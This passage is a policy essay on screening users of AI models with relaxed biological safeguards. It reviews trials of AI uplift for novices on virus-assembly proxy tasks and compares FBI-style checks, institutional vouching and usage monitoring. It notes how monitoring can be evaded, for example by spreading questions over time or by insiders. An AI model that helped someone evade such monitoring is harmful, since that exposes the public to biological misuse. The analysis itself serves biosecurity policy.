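For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapies use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other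 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its members also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

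This was surprising because models of the same period had scored well on tests. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers noted that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

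With only nine successes on the main outcome, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. They say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

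Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected more novices to succeed, predicting that 27 per cent would finish the core tasks with AI and 12 per cent without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they also considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and thought such a result would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial makes a fivefold effect improbable for the models of that summer. The outbreak forecast is an informed guess from a group that had overestimated how well novices would do.

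Evidence since then is mixed, and the more worrying results come from work done on computers. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. If robots do more of the handling, the manual skill that novices lacked in 2025 will matter less.

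The newest trial adds little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3, as aids to novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model helps novices materially, but the sample was tiny, one participant was an extreme outlier, and nobody did any laboratory work.

The most important limit of these trials for screening is that they studied novices. Applicants who can prove an affiliation and a research purpose will mostly be trained scientists. They already have the manual skills whose absence held the novices back, and they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has helped trained researchers more in other studies. A scheme that admits people on their credentials therefore selects those who could do the most with the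 model. The size of that risk is unknown, because nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with people who could do the laboratory work unaided.

### The case for a government check

Only a government can compare an applicant's name with classified files on terrorism and espionage. Without this check, a developer could give its least restricted model to someone the FBI is already investigating. A government can also apply the same criteria to a professor at a famous university and a technician at an unknown company. If several developers accepted its decision, scientists would need only one approval, and a person the government had refused could not try another of those developers. The FBI also learns of arrests after it has approved someone.

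An official decision should also be easier to contest, although that depends on how Congress writes the law. In July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the White House was vetting advanced models ad hoc, without due process. It said that even a scheme established by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals. These demands concern models, but a scientist who loses a tool she needs for her work has a similar claim to an explanation. The FBI's check only partly meets that claim, because an appeal cannot consider circumstances such as the age of a conviction, and someone refused because of a classified report might never learn enough to rebut it.

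Nationality is a harder problem, because export law would still treat foreigners differently even if Congress left the bar on citizens of Iran, Cuba and North Korea out of a check for AI users. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that sharing certain biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office counts as an export to Canada. An export licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their safety tests in weeks. Some companies may therefore use only American testers, which would exclude many of the best experts.

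Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to exempt approved organisations that test models for biological risk. In return, those organisations might have to screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. The exemption might cover only people from low-risk countries, and it would then help a British tester much more than an Iranian one. Their proposal leaves employers to screen individuals.

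### The case for vetting by institutions

An employer knows whether an applicant is a real person, what she works on and whether she has started to frighten her colleagues. It can answer a developer's questions within days, in any country, without a new law. It can also consider circumstances that the FBI must ignore, such as thirty years without another offense since a conviction.

But an employer also wants the research done and may keep quiet about a problem. A developer could address this by auditing the institutions it trusts. Experience with laboratories suggests that such audits should be unannounced. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a study of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules in which unannounced inspections revealed more of the high-risk violations. However, few AI developers employ inspectors who could visit a university, and many universities would probably refuse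 to let them in.

Researchers without an institution fare badly under either system. They can't get the FBI's check on their own because a registered laboratory has to request it. Anthropic's cyber programme deals with this problem by giving independent researchers a lower tier of access, and a biology programme could do the same. Small companies have a milder version of the problem. AEI, a free-market think tank, objects to government approval of models before release because established companies can absorb the costs more easily than start-ups. Larger companies also have this advantage as customers when they must show a developer their compliance procedures. A government form that takes everyone an hour and a half would be fairer to small companies, provided that Congress let them sponsor their own staff.

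Neither system can fully replace the other, because one examines records and the other conduct. Officials may also be reluctant to judge conduct. One of the former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that the agency worries about liability if its inspectors misjudge a risk, whereas with a checklist it can blame the laboratory for not following it. For the same reason, a government check on AI users would probably become a list of fixed criteria.

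### Adding usage monitoring

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. As one layer of protection, the developer vets users, limiting a dangerous model to approved groups and uses. It also monitors for misuse, restricts people who repeatedly trigger alerts, and protects the weights from theft.

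Some invented numbers illustrate how much each layer might contribute. Suppose again that 10 of 100,000 applicants intend harm and that a records check stops 2 of them while refusing about 500 harmless people. If monitoring then stops half of the dangerous people who get in, the two measures together stop 6, compared with 5 for monitoring alone. Adding the check therefore stops one more dangerous person and still refuses about 500 harmless people. Monitoring also makes mistakes, but a reviewer can ask a harmless user what she is doing before anyone cuts her off.

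The result depends on monitoring working equally well on everyone. Monitoring would work less well against a patient expert who spreads his questions over a year. If applicants receive the weights, nobody can monitor them, so the check would stop the same 2 people and monitoring would stop no one else.

### A virologist, a safety evaluator and a start-up engineer

If three people wanted to use a hosted model with its biological safeguards relaxed, a copy of the FBI check would require each of them to submit the existing form and fingerprints, and would screen them against the same nine grounds for refusal. Under institutional vouching, an employer would confirm each person's identity, job and purpose. A combined scheme would use vouching, a government records check where one is feasible, and monitoring by the developer.

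If a virologist working on Ebola vaccines at an American university already has FBI approval to handle the virus, repeating the same check before she can use a hazardous AI model would reveal nothing new about her. The check could be almost instant if the government confirmed her approval to the model's developer, as it already does for laboratories she visits. Her university could vouch for her just as easily.

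But she has the virus, the laboratory and the skill, which the novices in the trial did not have. If she meant harm, she might gain more from the model than either of the other applicants. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about insiders, who can bypass verification and monitoring and so weaken a model's built-in safeguards. Monitoring could pick up questions about an unrelated toxin, but misuse would be harder to detect in questions about making Ebola virus more dangerous, which a vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask. The developer could require a named colleague to see her most sensitive requests, much as some laboratories forbid anyone to work alone with a dangerous agent.

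A British safety evaluator in London tests models for biological risk before their release, and she needs a version that refuses almost nothing. A copy of the FBI's check on pathogen researchers would not work for her, because the FBI assesses only people who are already in the United States. Congress could change that, but the FBI would still have no British criminal records to search. The British government would have to check her, and the American government would have to accept the result.

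Vouching suits her much better, because a developer that wants its model tested probably knows her employer already. Export law may still delay her. Britain belongs to the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, so American companies can share some controlled biological information with her without a licence, but they would need one to share information about agents modified for military use. Monitoring her is also awkward, because her job is to ask the kinds of questions that monitoring is meant to flag. The developer could compare her questions with an agreed test plan and end her access the day the test finishes.

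The start-up engineer writes software at an eight-person company in California that helps laboratories design viruses for gene therapy. He has no publications, and his company has no biosafety committee. If the FBI check were simply copied for AI models, he could not apply, because no registered laboratory would request a check for him. If Congress let his company request one, he would answer the same nine questions as the virologist, and his lack of academic standing would not count against him. If he had used cannabis in the past year, as California allows, he would have to wait or lie. A pass would show the developer that he had no disqualifying record, but not that his company was genuine.

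Vouching is weak in his case because the founder vouching for him needs the product finished. A hospital or university working with the company would be a better sponsor. If his customers use the model through his software, approving him also gives access to people nobody has checked. The developer could require him to identify these customers and could monitor each one's traffic separately.

NTI's framework for managed access recommends widening access through secure interfaces that keep some oversight, which would suit the engineer. The developer could start him with an exemption that covers only gene therapy viruses and widen it after some months of use that fits his stated purpose. If he asked for the weights to run the model himself, the developer should refuse, because it could no longer see how he or his customers used the model.
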